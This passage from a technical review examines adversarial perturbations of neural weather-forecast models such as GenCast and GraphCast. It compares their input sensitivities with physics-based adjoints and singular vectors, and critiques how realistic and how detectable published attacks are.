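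Physics-based models have the same ambiguity. Vonich and Hakim describe 2005 work by Isaksen and colleagues on the perturbations that most reduced the error of a 48-hour forecast. Different ways of measuring the error gave markedly different perturbations that improved the forecast by similar amounts, and many of these perturbations made its first 12 hours worse.

### Whether learned models remove noise

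Vonich and Hakim cite the benchmark by Lehmann and colleagues to support the premise that learned weather models are strong denoisers. But GraphCast, the model that Vonich and Hakim optimised, was one of the models that failed to recover from noise in that benchmark, so the citation supports the premise better for other models.

A difference in amplitude could explain the conflicting results. The benchmark's noise, at one standard deviation of each variable, was roughly 15 K for 850 hPa temperature and 340 m for 500 hPa height. The optimised perturbations of Vonich and Hakim, at 0.33 K and 5.0 m, are about 45 and 70 times smaller. The white noise that GraphCast did damp was even weaker, at most a few metres of height. If GraphCast responded linearly to noise of any strength, it would damp strong noise by the same factor as weak noise. Its failure in the benchmark suggests that noise of one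 standard deviation is far outside the range where the linear approximation holds.

The experiments differ in other ways, so they don't prove that amplitude is the cause. Vonich and Hakim perturbed only the geopotential in a 1° version of GraphCast, while Lehmann and colleagues perturbed every surface and atmospheric variable in the operational 0.25° version. Running one version with the same noise at amplitudes from 1% to 100% of a standard deviation would show whether amplitude is the cause.

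Another test in the benchmark supports the idea that GraphCast at least partly damps fine noise. Lehmann and colleagues started four models from pure white noise, and all four acted as low-pass filters, weakening the short waves. Aurora and SFNO then produced realistic weather, but GraphCast and AIFS produced only shapeless, noisy fields. A model can therefore weaken short waves without recovering a realistic atmosphere, and only the weakening matters for inert noise in δ.

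Noise amplitude cannot explain the differences between models in the benchmark, because all of them received noise of the same relative strength. Amplitude does affect which models recover, however. With ten times as much noise, SFNO's error grew rapidly, while the errors of Aurora and AIFS still settled at a stable value.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from what the networks predict. GraphCast and AIFS predict the change from the current state to the next and add it to the input. Noise in the input therefore reaches the output unless the network predicts a change that cancels it. Aurora predicts the next state directly and has to construct every detail. When Lehmann and colleagues trained a small version of Aurora to predict changes instead, its long forecasts became unstable, and the 2 m temperature diverged after 72 days. SFNO improved under the same modification,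 perhaps because it already had a direct connection from input to output. The team did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS, so the explanation remains a hypothesis for those two.

GraphCast's damping of weak noise is not enough to establish that grid-scale noise is inert in an attack on GenCast, such as the one by Imgrund and colleagues. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) compared four learned ensemble models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. GenCast and AIFS-ENS, the ensemble version of AIFS, both use random perturbations with no spatial correlation, and both accumulated kinetic energy at high wavenumbers. This noise comes from inside the models during the forecast, so the result does not show how they treat noise in the starting state. Finding that out for GenCast requires running the filtering experiment on GenCast itself.

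## Which structures learned and physics-based models are most sensitive to

Filtering a perturbation and rerunning the forecast shows which parts of it a learned model responds to, but not whether the atmosphere would respond to the same parts. Physics-based models can serve as a reference for the atmosphere's response. Since the early 1990s, meteorologists have calculated which small changes to these models' starting states alter their forecasts most. Many of these changes look strange on a weather map.

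### Adjoint gradients and singular vectors

Let K be a single number computed from the forecast, such as the mean kinetic energy of the wind over a bay. Its gradient with respect to the starting state is

g = Jᵀ ∂K/∂F

where J is the Jacobian from the previous section and ∂K/∂F the gradient of K with respect to the forecast values. For a physics-based model, a separate program, the adjoint model, multiplies by Jᵀ without ever storing J. Automatic differentiation does the same for a neural network. Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, spell out the equivalence: the backward pass corresponds to the adjoint model, and a forward pass of derivatives corresponds to the tangent-linear model, which computes Jδ. An adversarial attack on a learned model therefore starts from the same quantity that meteorologists call an adjoint sensitivity.

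The gradient gives the effect of changing each value by one unit. To decide whether a change of 1 K is larger or smaller than a change of 1 m/s, we need a norm, a measure of size for the whole perturbation. Write it as ‖δ‖² = δᵀCδ, with C a matrix of weights. Among all small perturbations of size ε, the one that raises K most is

δ = ε C⁻¹g / √(gᵀC⁻¹g)

so one gradient yields a different perturbation for each choice of C.

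A singular vector needs no target K. It is the δ that maximises the growth ratio

σ² = (Jδ)ᵀE(Jδ) / (δᵀCδ)

in which E defines the norm at the end of the forecast. The previous section used a plain sum of squares for both norms. Buehner (2004), in *Predicting forecast uncertainty with singular vectors and ensemble-derived analysis error covariances*, notes that the most unstable perturbations depend on both choices, and that ECMWF and the US Naval Research Laboratory were using total energy. For dry air this norm is

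‖δ‖² = ½ ∫∫ (δu² + δv² + (c_p/T_r) δT²) ds dp + ½ (R T_r/p_r) ∫ δp_s² ds

where s is horizontal area, p pressure, p_s surface pressure and c_p the specific heat of air (about 1,006 J per kg per K). The reference values T_r and p_r are typically 270 K and 1000 hPa. With these numbers, a temperature change of 1 K counts as much as a wind change of 1.9 m/s. A surface pressure change of 1 hPa counts only as much as a wind change of 0.28 m/s through the whole column.

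The formula omits humidity and geopotential. A dry physics-based model doesn't need a geopotential term because it computes geopotential from temperature and surface pressure. In most learned models, geopotential is a separate input, so an attacker could change it without increasing the norm.

### What grows fastest in a physics-based model

In midlatitudes, the leading singular vectors of physics-based models lie mainly in the lower and middle troposphere, near jets and strong temperature contrasts. Westerly winds strengthen with height, and the singular vectors tilt westward with height, against this shear. Tilted warm and cold bands, or bands of opposite rotation, lie above one another, and their effects on the surrounding wind largely cancel.

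The shear then straightens them. If the wind is 15 m/s stronger at 500 hPa than at 850 hPa, the top of the pattern moves 1,300 km farther than the bottom in a day. A band that leaned west by that distance is then upright, and its effects at different heights add up. As it straightens, the perturbation draws energy from the background flow. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, calls this the Orr mechanism and recalls that it led him to singular vectors while he was trying to explain why forecast errors varied with a large-scale flow pattern over the Pacific and North America.

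A perturbation can grow in this way even when each of its components shrinks. For example, suppose two patterns of unit size differ in direction by only 10°, and one shrinks to 0.9 and the other to 0.3 over the forecast. Their difference grows 3.5-fold, from 0.17 to 0.61, because the patterns almost cancel at the start and cancel less as one decays faster than the other.

Using the energy norm, Palmer and his colleague Franco Molteni found that singular vectors shifted over two days from sub-synoptic scales, smaller than highs and lows, to synoptic scales. The initial patterns need not resemble weather, but they develop into balanced disturbances. ECMWF's ensemble has used singular vectors since 1992, and without them its spread would still have been too small in 2017.

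This is a serious reason not to judge an adversarial perturbation by its appearance. A perturbation that tilts against the shear, is finer than a weather system and resembles nothing familiar on a weather chart may exploit an instability that the atmosphere also has, so finding one in an attack on GenCast would not show a flaw in GenCast.

The argument doesn't extend to every kind of small-scale structure, however. Palmer and Molteni's first calculations used a model that resolved wavelengths down to about 1,900 km, so their "sub-synoptic" structures were much larger than grid-scale noise on a 0.25° grid, which has a wavelength of 56 km. Palmer also recounts that when Tony Hollingsworth of ECMWF added uncorrelated noise to the initial conditions of the centre's physics-based model, the model's diffusion damped it exponentially. Palmer considers that damping unrealistic, so the experiment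 is a guide to the model's behaviour rather than the atmosphere's. Still, an attack that relies on grid-scale noise has no precedent in these singular vectors.

### How the norm shapes the perturbation

Part of a perturbation's appearance comes from the norm and would change if we measured size differently. Suppose the gradient is equally strong for three wind patterns with wavelengths of 8,000, 1,000 and 100 km. The formula δ ∝ C⁻¹g then gives these amplitudes, relative to the longest wave:

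| Norm at the start | 8,000 km | 1,000 km | 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Enstrophy (squared vorticity) | 1 | 1/64 | 1/6,400 |
| Analysis error, with assumed variances of 1, 1 and 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The energy norm treats all three alike. The enstrophy norm penalizes short waves more heavily because, for a given wind strength, a wave's vorticity is inversely proportional to its wavelength. For an analysis-error norm, C is the inverse of the analysis error covariance matrix, so C⁻¹g allows large changes only where analyses are likely to have errors of that size.

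An analysis-error norm should therefore give broader structures than the energy norm when the gradient contains much fine detail, because errors at neighbouring points are correlated. These structures may still be smaller than weather systems, since observations determine the largest scales well. Palmer describes the leading singular vectors of both norms as typically sub-synoptic at the start, unlike those of the enstrophy norm. He considers energy a good approximation to the analysis-error norm, which is harder to compute. The two norms may differ only modestly in a coarse model that contains no grid-scale waves, and more in a model with a 28 km grid.

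The limit that Imgrund and colleagues place on each variable's standard deviation is also a norm of this kind. It implies that errors at neighbouring grid points are independent, and that errors in wind are independent of errors in height. Fine noise in the resulting perturbation may come from this norm rather than from anything peculiar to the network. Testing this would require optimising a perturbation in a physics-based model under the same limit.

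### Different perturbations with equal effects

In *The structure and realism of sensitivity perturbations*, Isaksen, Fisher and Andersson (2004) tested the effect of the norm at ECMWF on real forecasts from December 2001 and January 2002. For each day, they looked for the change to the analysis that would most reduce the error of the 48-hour forecast north of 30°N. They ran this search with three norms: energy, background error covariance, and the Hessian norm, which approximates the analysis-error norm. All three searches used the same measure of forecast error and differed only in how they measured the initial change.

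In one case, a 48-hour forecast for early January 2002 had temperature errors of up to 12 K east of Japan, at about 650 hPa. Changing the initial temperature over Japan by 1.2 K corrected these errors, which implies that the change grew tenfold in two days.

The perturbations differed markedly but brought similar improvements over days two to seven. Isaksen and colleagues explain that many different changes can remove much of the error on day two, and that any change that does so also delays the error's later growth.

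For all three norms, the altered forecasts fitted observations worse than the originals did during the first 12 hours. After that, they fitted better. In the journal version, Isaksen, Fisher and colleagues (2005) add that the early misfit grew with the number of iterations. They conclude that the detailed structure of these perturbations does not represent the actual analysis error.

These perturbations grew in a physics-based model and produced better forecasts of the real weather days later, so the sensitivity was probably real. But they were not plausible in the narrow sense of agreeing with the day's observations. An adversarial perturbation could likewise exploit a real instability and still conflict with the observations of the next few hours. Isaksen and colleagues found the misfit in statistics over many cases, so it might be hard to detect in a single case.

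Long optimisation can add noise to perturbations in physics-based models as well as neural networks. Klinker and colleagues, as cited by Isaksen and colleagues, stopped after three iterations because further ones amplified noise from contracting directions, which are patterns that shrink during the forecast. Early iterations mostly use patterns with high gain, while later iterations turn to contracting patterns, which require much larger changes. For example, correcting a remaining forecast error of 0.1 K through a pattern with a gain of 0.01 requires adding 10 K of that pattern. Attacks on learned models run for 50 to 1,000 iterations. Their size limits rule out 10 K changes, but the same tendency applies within those limits.

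### A learned model and an adjoint on the same storm

James Doyle and colleagues used the adjoint of COAMPS, a US Navy physics-based model, to study Cyclone Xynthia, which hit western Europe in February 2010. They wanted to find which features of the starting state most affected the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, repeated the calculation with the learned model SFNO. They ran six forecast steps from the ERA5 state at 12 UTC on 26 February, averaged the kinetic energy over the bay and differentiated that average with respect to the starting state.

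The two models' sensitivity maps are very similar. In both, the storm depended strongly on moisture in an atmospheric river, a long band of humid air stretching from near the Azores towards Portugal. The most important part was a filament about 40 km wide, and drier air on either side of it also favoured the storm. Both models also showed an S-shaped pattern in the north-south wind west of Portugal. Vertically, the moisture pattern leaned against the sloping warm front, and in SFNO it reached from the surface to about 450 hPa.

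This case strengthens the argument that fine structure can be physical. The adjoint of COAMPS, run with moist processes on a 45 km grid, produced finer patterns than SFNO did, even though SFNO's 0.25° grid is finer. Baño-Medina and colleagues attribute SFNO's coarser patterns to the low effective resolution of learned models. A physically meaningful perturbation to humidity might therefore contain more detail than an attack on SFNO would produce.

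They also found that SFNO's strongest sensitivities were weaker than those of COAMPS, but the totals over the map were similar, so more of SFNO's sensitivity was in places that should hardly matter. An attack optimiser with sign-type steps would amplify this weak background sensitivity until it was as strong as the useful pattern.

SFNO also depended more on geopotential than on any other variable, which masked the influence of the others. Geopotential is not a state variable in COAMPS, so the adjoint maps show no sensitivity to compare with SFNO's. Baño-Medina and colleagues saw the same dependence in two typhoons and suspect that the links between variables in SFNO are not fully consistent. The third difference was SFNO's positive sensitivity to upper-level relative humidity, for which they knew of no physical reason.

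To test the gradients, they turned them into perturbations of realistic size and ran SFNO forward. The perturbation to each variable was

δ = 0.4 · w · ∂K/∂x

where w is the squared difference between the 36-hour forecast and the starting state at that point. This kept the largest changes to about 1 m/s and 1 K. Adding the perturbation strengthened the winds and subtracting it weakened them, by up to 70 m²/s² in each direction, in a storm whose kinetic energy exceeded 200 m²/s². The near-symmetry indicates that the response was close to linear. The change followed the storm, and when they moved the perturbation 20° west, the forecast hardly changed. Surface pressure responded less than it had in COAMPS.

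The weighting w has the same effect as choosing a norm in which C⁻¹ is a diagonal matrix of the w values. Because w is small wherever the weather changes little in 36 hours, it suppresses much of the background sensitivity. An attack without such a weighting would follow the gradient everywhere, so the clean behaviour of these perturbations doesn't carry over to it. The comparison is also qualitative, since the two models started from different analyses and used different variables, levels and grids. Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data, though it made up a tiny share.

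### Where other learned models look for information

Forecast changes in the midlatitudes mostly travel eastward with the prevailing winds, so a physically sensible gradient should lie upstream of the target and move further upstream as lead time increases. Xynthia's sensitivities moved further upstream between 24 and 48 hours, and two other learned models show the same pattern.

GraphDOP, an experimental ECMWF model, forecasts directly from observations without an analysis. Laloyaux and colleagues examined its forecasts of surface pressure in Ireland on 8 November 2022, when the remains of Hurricane Martin arrived. They computed how sensitive these forecasts were to one satellite channel that responds to water vapour in the middle troposphere. The 24-hour forecast was sensitive to observations just west of Ireland, around the storm. The 48-hour and 72-hour forecasts were sensitive to observations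 further west, around the low-pressure systems of those days.

GraphDOP's sensitivity pattern developed during training. For a 12-hour temperature forecast at Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean, sensitivities were weak after 1,500 training iterations. By 50,000 they formed a clear pattern, strongest to the west, where the island's weather comes from. The model's internal grid has a spacing of about 110 km, so these maps show the location of its sensitivity better than its fine structure. Because GraphDOP takes observations directly as input, an attacker who can alter satellite readings could use the gradient behind these maps as it stands, without assimilation smoothing the result.

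Perkan and colleagues calculated how the forecast error of their model, ConvCastNet, depended on its starting state. For Hurricane Ian, they started the forecast on 23 September 2022 and examined days 6, 8, 10 and 12. Up to day 8, sensitivity to the east-west wind stayed mostly in the middle troposphere over the Caribbean. On days 10 and 12 it also extended upstream to the Pacific, Asia and Europe, with little crossing into the Southern Hemisphere. Hurricane Fiona, which lay downstream of Ian, had little influence. Based on the signs of the gradient, moving the subtropical jet slightly south at the start would have improved the forecast.

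Average sensitivities over 2020 to 2022 were also reasonable, and were greatest near the eastern edges of Asia and North America, where many storms form. But ConvCastNet's 3° grid cannot represent wavelengths shorter than about 670 km, so the results cannot show whether a full-resolution model responds to mesoscale noise. The study also included no physics-based adjoint.

Gradient maps can be easy to overinterpret. Perkan and colleagues found that eight-day forecast errors at 40–50°N were sensitive to humidity near the equator. Yet when they replaced the model's tropical fields with ERA5 throughout the forecast, midlatitude forecasts did not improve significantly. They suggest that stronger influences from middle and high latitudes overwhelmed the tropical one. Part of the tropical gradient may instead have been spurious, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

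The results for GraphCast and NeuralGCM are less favourable. Tian and colleagues examined the tangent-linear and adjoint versions of both models. Standard checks of these derivatives test whether Jδ approaches the actual change in the forecast as δ shrinks, and whether (Jδ)ᵀy equals δᵀ(Jᵀy) for any y. A network can pass both checks and still have spurious sensitivities, because they test only whether the derivatives are correct for the model, not whether the model resembles the atmosphere. The comparison with MPAS-A in the previous section tests that resemblance, and GraphCast's sensitivities differed clearly from those that physics predicts.

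The contrast with Xynthia may be due to differences in the model, the target or the lead time, among other things. One favourable case is not enough to show that the gradients of learned models are generally physical.

### Singular vectors of learned models

Scher and Messori (2020) were the first to compute singular vectors of a neural weather model, in *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts*. Such models were then much less accurate than physics-based ones. Their network predicted only 500 hPa geopotential on a 2.5° grid over the Northern Hemisphere, so it was small enough to compute the whole Jacobian with one backward pass per output value. The same method would take about 235 million passes for GraphCast.

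Scher and Messori used the singular vectors to start an ensemble, which was about as skilful as one started from random noise. Random noise is usually a poor choice in a physics-based model. Small errors also did not grow exponentially in the network, although they must in a chaotic system. Scher and Messori called this a warning sign that the network was not modelling the atmosphere's dynamics. Current models are much better, so the study is mainly of historical interest, but its question about error growth remains.

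The method in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* avoids computing the full Jacobian. It adds a noise pattern to the starting state, runs the forecast and subtracts the unperturbed forecast. It then removes any part of this difference that resembles earlier patterns, rescales the rest and uses it as the next perturbation. The method records how the patterns turn into one another in a small matrix. The singular vectors of this matrix, converted back to the full grid, approximate those of the model.

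The study applied this to the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather, north of 35°N, for every day from December 2024 to February 2025. It measured perturbation size by energy, leaving out the surface pressure term. Eight noise patterns and 12 rounds gave 96 patterns, in a space of 13 million variables. If spread evenly, the chosen amplitude would correspond to about 0.2 m/s of wind or 0.1 K of temperature at every point.

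The singular vectors grew from the start, whereas random noise shrank in the first step. After 48 hours, the remaining noise had formed patterns similar to the initial singular vectors, but it took about four days to regain its original size. In a typical case, fewer than a third of the 96 singular values exceeded one.

The growing patterns had the scale of weather systems. Their temperature changes were strongest near the surface and their wind changes near the jet streams, and in a global run they were absent from the tropics. In the classic picture, by contrast, the initial pattern is finer and the wind changes near the jet strengthen later. The method probably accounts for some of the difference, because it builds its patterns from forecasts that Pangu-Weather has smoothed. With 96 patterns for 13 million variables, it could also easily miss a fine, tilted structure with higher growth.

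These singular vectors are also not balanced in the sense of the earlier tests. The study changed temperature and wind but not geopotential, so warmer layers did not become thicker. The perturbations still grew, so a perturbation can fail the hydrostatic test and yet produce weather-like growth in a learned model.

A learned model can damp almost all small-scale noise and still be vulnerable to one particular small-scale pattern, so the damping of random noise is also weaker evidence than it seems. Random noise spreads its variance over all directions, so its growth depends on the average of the squared gains. If a model with 13 million inputs reduced every pattern to a tenth of its size, except for one that it amplified a hundredfold, random noise would shrink to 0.104 of its size instead of 0.100. That difference would be easy to miss, but an attacker who followed the gradient would find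 the exceptional pattern quickly.

### Very small errors

In the atmosphere, very small errors grow much faster than large ones. A slight disturbance can shift a thunderstorm within hours, and the displaced storm then affects larger systems. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits how far better observations can extend a forecast. Reducing the initial error a thousandfold would gain about ten days if errors of every size doubled once a day, but only about ten hours if the smallest errors doubled every hour.

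Tobias Selz and George Craig tested for this effect in 2023 by comparing Pangu-Weather with ICON, the German weather service's physics-based model. According to *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, ICON strongly amplified very small errors, whereas error growth in Pangu-Weather did not depend on the size of the initial error. Pangu-Weather therefore has no mechanism for a tiny error to catch up with a larger one.

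Later work supports this finding but links it to the model's time step. In the experiments by Hassanzadeh and colleagues described in the previous section, only the 1-hour version of Pangu-Weather, which soon loses skill, showed rapid growth from the smallest scales. A neural network can therefore show this growth, but the versions that forecast well over many days seem to lack it.

These models respond too weakly to fine disturbances on average, so random small-scale changes affect them less than they affect the real atmosphere. This is the opposite of spurious sensitivity, and its practical importance is open to dispute. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* quotes Durran and Gingrich, who argued in 2014 that butterfly-scale disturbances hardly matter because larger-scale errors dwarf them. Adversarial perturbations are usually close to the analysis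 error in size, far above the range in which the butterfly effect dominates.

### Recognising a spurious sensitivity

The clearest sign of a spurious sensitivity would be the absence of a counterpart in a physics-based adjoint for the same case and norm. Both gradients would need the same starting state, target, lead time and grid. If g₁ is the gradient of the learned model and g₂ that of the physics-based one, we can compare them through

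c = g₁ᵀC⁻¹g₂ / √(gᵀ₁C⁻¹g₁ · gᵀ₂C⁻¹g₂)

When perturbations are small, the one that is best for attacking the learned model has a fraction c of the greatest effect that any perturbation of that size could have in the physics-based model. A value of c near one means that both models share the sensitivity, while a value near zero means that the attack would have almost no effect in the physics-based model. Repeating the calculation with only some scales, levels or variables would show where the two models disagree.

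The variables must also match. A physics-based model raises the pressure surfaces when its air warms, but a learned model receives heights and temperatures as separate inputs. Let H be the matrix that converts a temperature change into the corresponding geopotential change through the hypsometric equation, with surface pressure fixed. The learned model's comparable sensitivity to temperature is then g_T + Hᵀg_Φ, where g_T and g_Φ are its gradients for temperature and geopotential. Using this sum would make SFNO's large response to geopotential comparable to COAMPS's response to temperature. If a strong response to geopotential disappears in this sum, only an unbalanced perturbation could exploit it.

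A learned model's sensitivity may also lack a physics-based counterpart because of limitations in the adjoint. An adjoint without moist processes shows no sensitivity to condensation, and a coarse one shows none to fine filaments. Adjoints also rely on a linear approximation that usually fails after a few days, so checking a longer attack would require running the full perturbation through the physics-based model. Agreement between two different physics-based models would make the reference more trustworthy.

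SFNO's response to upper-level humidity in the Xynthia case is a good candidate for such a test. At 200 hPa and −55 °C, raising relative humidity by ten percentage points adds less than 0.01 g of vapour per kilogram of air, compared with about 0.9 g at 850 hPa and 10 °C. That little vapour can release hardly any latent heat. If the same change left the storm unaltered in COAMPS but strengthened it in SFNO, the sensitivity would be spurious, even if the perturbation were smooth.

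## Attacks limited only by the size of the perturbation

None of the published attacks on learned weather models appears to include a comparison with a physics-based adjoint. Their evidence on realism consists of a limit on δ, some statistical checks and the look of the false forecasts. Three of them leave the pattern of δ almost entirely to the optimiser:

| | Target model | Limit on δ | Realism examined | Not examined |
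|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues | GenCast, 1° | Standard deviation of each variable over the globe, zero mean | Total variance of δ, look of the forecasts | Correlation, spectrum and balance of δ |
| Deng and colleagues | GraphCast, 1° | Three standard deviations at each value | Range of the perturbed values, each variable's pattern, shape of the storm tracks | Balance between variables |
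| Froelich and Engelke | GraphCast, 0.25° | Standard attack, no limit stated | Gradients and sharpness of the forecasts | All properties of δ |

### The noise limit in the GenCast attack

Imgrund and colleagues randomly chose 100 sites from the world's 1,000 most populous urban areas and gave each a random date in 2022. For every site, they ran separate attacks to raise the forecast wind speed, temperature and rainfall, changing GenCast's input two days before the target time. They judged each attack by the median of five ensemble members so that its success did not depend on a single random draw. At the highest noise limit, the attacks raised forecast wind speed by an average of 30.7 m/s, temperature by 24.6 °C and 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm.

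The limit comes from an estimate of what one satellite could contribute. About 100 satellites supply data to ECMWF's analyses, so Imgrund and colleagues attribute roughly 1% of the observation error to each. To be cautious, they let the attacker raise the noise by only 0.25% of the background error, which is usually smaller than the observation error. They estimate the background error as the difference between a one-step GenCast forecast and the analysis for the same time.

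This 0.25% is the increase in total noise, not the size of δ. If the background error has a standard deviation of σ_b and δ adds independent noise with a standard deviation of ε, the total standard deviation is √(σ_b² + ε²). For the total to exceed σ_b by 0.25%, ε must be about 7% of σ_b, which is 28 times larger than 0.25%. Ueyama and colleagues, who reran the attack, used a limit of 0.07 in normalised units and attribute that value to the original implementation. The claim that the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements also seems to refer to the rise in noise, since the algorithm doesn't limit how many values change and will generally change all of them.

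The limit applies to the whole globe, so it hardly restricts local peaks. On a 1° grid of 65,160 points, a circle of 500 km radius at the equator contains about 64 points. If an attack put its entire allowance for one variable into that circle, the change there could reach more than twice the usual background error. The zero-mean condition would not prevent this, because a tiny opposite change everywhere else would keep the mean at zero.

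Sites farther from the equator needed somewhat more noise before the forecast became extreme. This may be because the grid is unevenly spaced, as Imgrund and colleagues suspect. Their formula doesn't weight grid points by area, and a circle at 60° latitude holds about twice as many points as one of the same size at the equator. By the same arithmetic, a given allowance permits a change only 71% as strong there. Tropical forecasts may also be easier to disturb for other reasons, such as the weaker link between wind and height in the tropics.

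The optimiser rescales the gradient separately for each variable but, unlike the sign-type steps described earlier, keeps its relative strength from place to place. Regions with a weak gradient should therefore change little, which should reduce the noise in δ. However, each of the 50 iterations follows the gradient of a different random forecast, computed with two denoising steps instead of the full sequence. The random parts of these gradients cancel only partly, and the remainder adds noise to δ.

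### What the variance test can detect

Imgrund and colleagues base their claim of indistinguishability on a chi-square test of the variance that assumes σ_b is known exactly. When n independent errors are each divided by σ_b, the sum of their squares follows a chi-square distribution with mean n and standard deviation √(2n). An attack increases the expected sum to n(1 + ε²/σ_b²), and the defender raises an alarm if the sum is improbably large.

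For comparison, they ran the same test on two attacks that other researchers had designed for diffusion models, the type of network that GenCast is:

| Probability of detection | Wind | Temperature | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues' attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| AdvDM | > 99.99% | 99.92% | > 99.99% |

These rates apply to the smallest perturbation that makes the forecast extreme, where Imgrund and colleagues define "extreme" by the 99th percentile of yearly maximum deviations. On average, this perturbation increased the noise by about 0.08% for wind and temperature and by less than 0.05% for rain. The largest changes, such as the 30.7 m/s of extra wind, required the full 0.25%, so the low detection rates do not apply to them. DP-Attacker reached the temperature threshold with less than 0.25%, and the test already detected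 46% of those attacks. Because the test depends only on size, it should detect any attack of the same size equally often.

A perturbation at the full size limit raises the variance by 0.5%. If a state contained five million independent errors, its measured variance would fluctuate by only 0.06% by chance, so a rise eight times as large would be obvious. Real background errors, however, are correlated between neighbouring points and levels. If every hundred values amounted to one independent error, the chance fluctuation would be 0.6%, which would hide the attack. A test that assumes independent errors therefore overstates how much a defender can learn from total size.

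The test is also far from the best that such a well-informed defender could use. It treats δ as random Gaussian noise, although an optimisation produces δ, and it ignores the location of each value. Suppose that only 1% of the background-error variance in some field lies at wavelengths under 400 km, and that δ is white noise at the full limit. On a 1° grid, 69% of the variance of white noise lies at those wavelengths, so δ would raise the short-wave variance by about 35%. Chance would change it by only about 1%, because some 22,500 harmonics fall in this range, so a single field would be enough to expose the attack. If δ instead had the same spectrum as the background error, the variance would rise by 0.5% at every scale and this comparison would not help.

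The test thus supports only the claim that attacks that barely make the forecast extreme are hard to distinguish from natural noise by their total size. Imgrund and colleagues report no measure of the perturbations' spatial correlation, spectrum or balance, and they show maps of the false forecasts but not of the perturbations. They acknowledge that forecasting centres already check whether observations are consistent with their neighbours and with earlier values. They argue that such checks are designed for natural errors and would miss an attack, but they do not test this. Since the code is public, other researchers could generate the perturbations and measure their structure.

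The final version, which appeared at a computer security conference in October 2025, contains no structural test either. In a new paragraph, Imgrund and colleagues concede that physical inconsistencies might reveal an attack, because their method does not enforce strict physical dependencies. Their April 2025 preprint reported the same test without this concession. They also note in the new paragraph that natural observations violate such dependencies through measurement error, and that genuine extreme weather looks anomalous too. Both points are fair, and the balance tests described earlier allow for measurement error.

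### Plausible and implausible false forecasts

In their case studies, Imgrund and colleagues examined the opposite kind of attack, which conceals or moves a real event. They applied the maximum allowed noise two and a half days before each event peaked.

For Cyclone Amphan, which struck India and Bangladesh in May 2020, the attack minimised rain over the target region. In the altered forecast, the storm rained out over the ocean and weakened before it reached land. This sequence is believable, which suggests that an attack can succeed without producing an obviously unrealistic forecast. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the attack reduced the wind at the real landfall site and raised it elsewhere. The centre of low pressure moved with the wind, although pressure was not part of the objective, so GenCast evidently kept wind and pressure consistent in its forecast.

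But both results are about the forecasts, and a realistic forecast is weak evidence that δ was realistic. Imgrund and colleagues also say that the Amphan perturbations themselves look plausible, but they give no measurement to support this.

The attack worked less well on the European heatwave of July 2006. It minimised temperature in the eastern part of the affected area, but the forecast lost the heat in neighbouring areas too. Around the North Sea it predicted 5 to 10 °C, which Imgrund and colleagues call unnaturally mild. "Unnaturally cold" would be more accurate, because the sea surface is usually around 15 °C in July and would warm any air that cold. They suggest that an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a chosen temperature instead of the lowest possible one. This would make the forecast look more normal, but the attack might still reach its target through the same spurious sensitivity.

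The results for invented extremes raise a similar doubt. The average rise, 24.6 °C, would bring Ho Chi Minh City to more than 50 °C in the early evening, well above any temperature recorded in Vietnam. Tropical sites were, if anything, easier to attack, so the warming is unlikely to have been confined to cooler places. No small change to the real atmosphere could produce such heat in two days, so at least part of the response at the full limit must be spurious. The weaker attacks produced events that are rare but possible, so this argument does not apply to them.

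### Rain that disappears

Ueyama and colleagues tested the same attack more closely in their work on reducing rainfall. They applied it to 219 cases of extreme rain from 2022, changing temperature and wind in only one of GenCast's two input states, 12 hours before the target time. Rain in the target area, about 4° across, fell by 95% on average. In several cases, especially in India and Mozambique, the rain almost vanished without increasing nearby, which they consider unrealistic.

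This objection is reasonable but not conclusive. The threshold for an extreme event is about 67 mm above normal in 12 hours, roughly all the vapour in a very moist column of tropical air. Such rain requires winds to bring in more moisture. If a perturbation weakens that inflow, the vapour can stay in the surrounding air for a while without falling as rain. One could settle the matter by adding up the vapour and rain over a wider region and checking whether any water is missing.

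Changes far from the target are harder to defend. Outside the target area, the attack altered 12-hour rainfall by about 0.4 mm at a typical grid point, nearly a third of the global 12-hour average. A gentler method by the same team altered it by at most 0.01 mm, so random variation between GenCast runs cannot have caused the 0.4 mm change. Wind at 50 m/s carries weather only about 2,000 km in 12 hours, so the distant changes must come from parts of δ far from the target, or from signals that the network passes on faster than the wind would. The objective rewarded neither effect, and the limit on standard deviation did little to prevent them.

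The researchers also compared GenCast's internal values during an attack with those it computes from the actual analyses. Over the 20 steps in which GenCast refines each forecast, the values from the attacked input first approached those from the actual analyses, then moved sharply away after about step 14. Inside the target area this is weak evidence, since a forecast without heavy rain should have different internal values. A similar departure outside the area is more suspicious, because the weather there should not have changed.

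Ueyama and colleagues found the largest changes at upper levels and took this as a sign of implausibility. The limit on perturbation size may partly explain this pattern. Winds vary more near the jet streams than near the ground, so a limit set in normalised units allows larger changes in metres per second near the jet streams. If the attack reached the limit at every level, the pattern would reflect the natural variability of each level, and little could be inferred from it about which levels GenCast responds to.

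### Moving cyclones in GraphCast

Deng and colleagues' method, Cyc-Attack, targets the storm track that a separate program, TempestExtremes, extracts from a forecast. TempestExtremes is not differentiable, so they trained a neural network to imitate it. Cyc-Attack first uses this network to find a false forecast that contains the desired track. It then searches for a change to GraphCast's two input states that would make the model produce that forecast over 38 steps, or nine and a half days.

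This second search has a much looser limit than the one for GenCast, allowing each value to change by up to three standard deviations of its variable. For the height of the 500 hPa surface, that is about 1,000 m, while ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses typically differ by 2.5 m. The average change is only 0.05 standard deviations, but that would still be about 17 m for the 500 hPa height if all variables changed equally.

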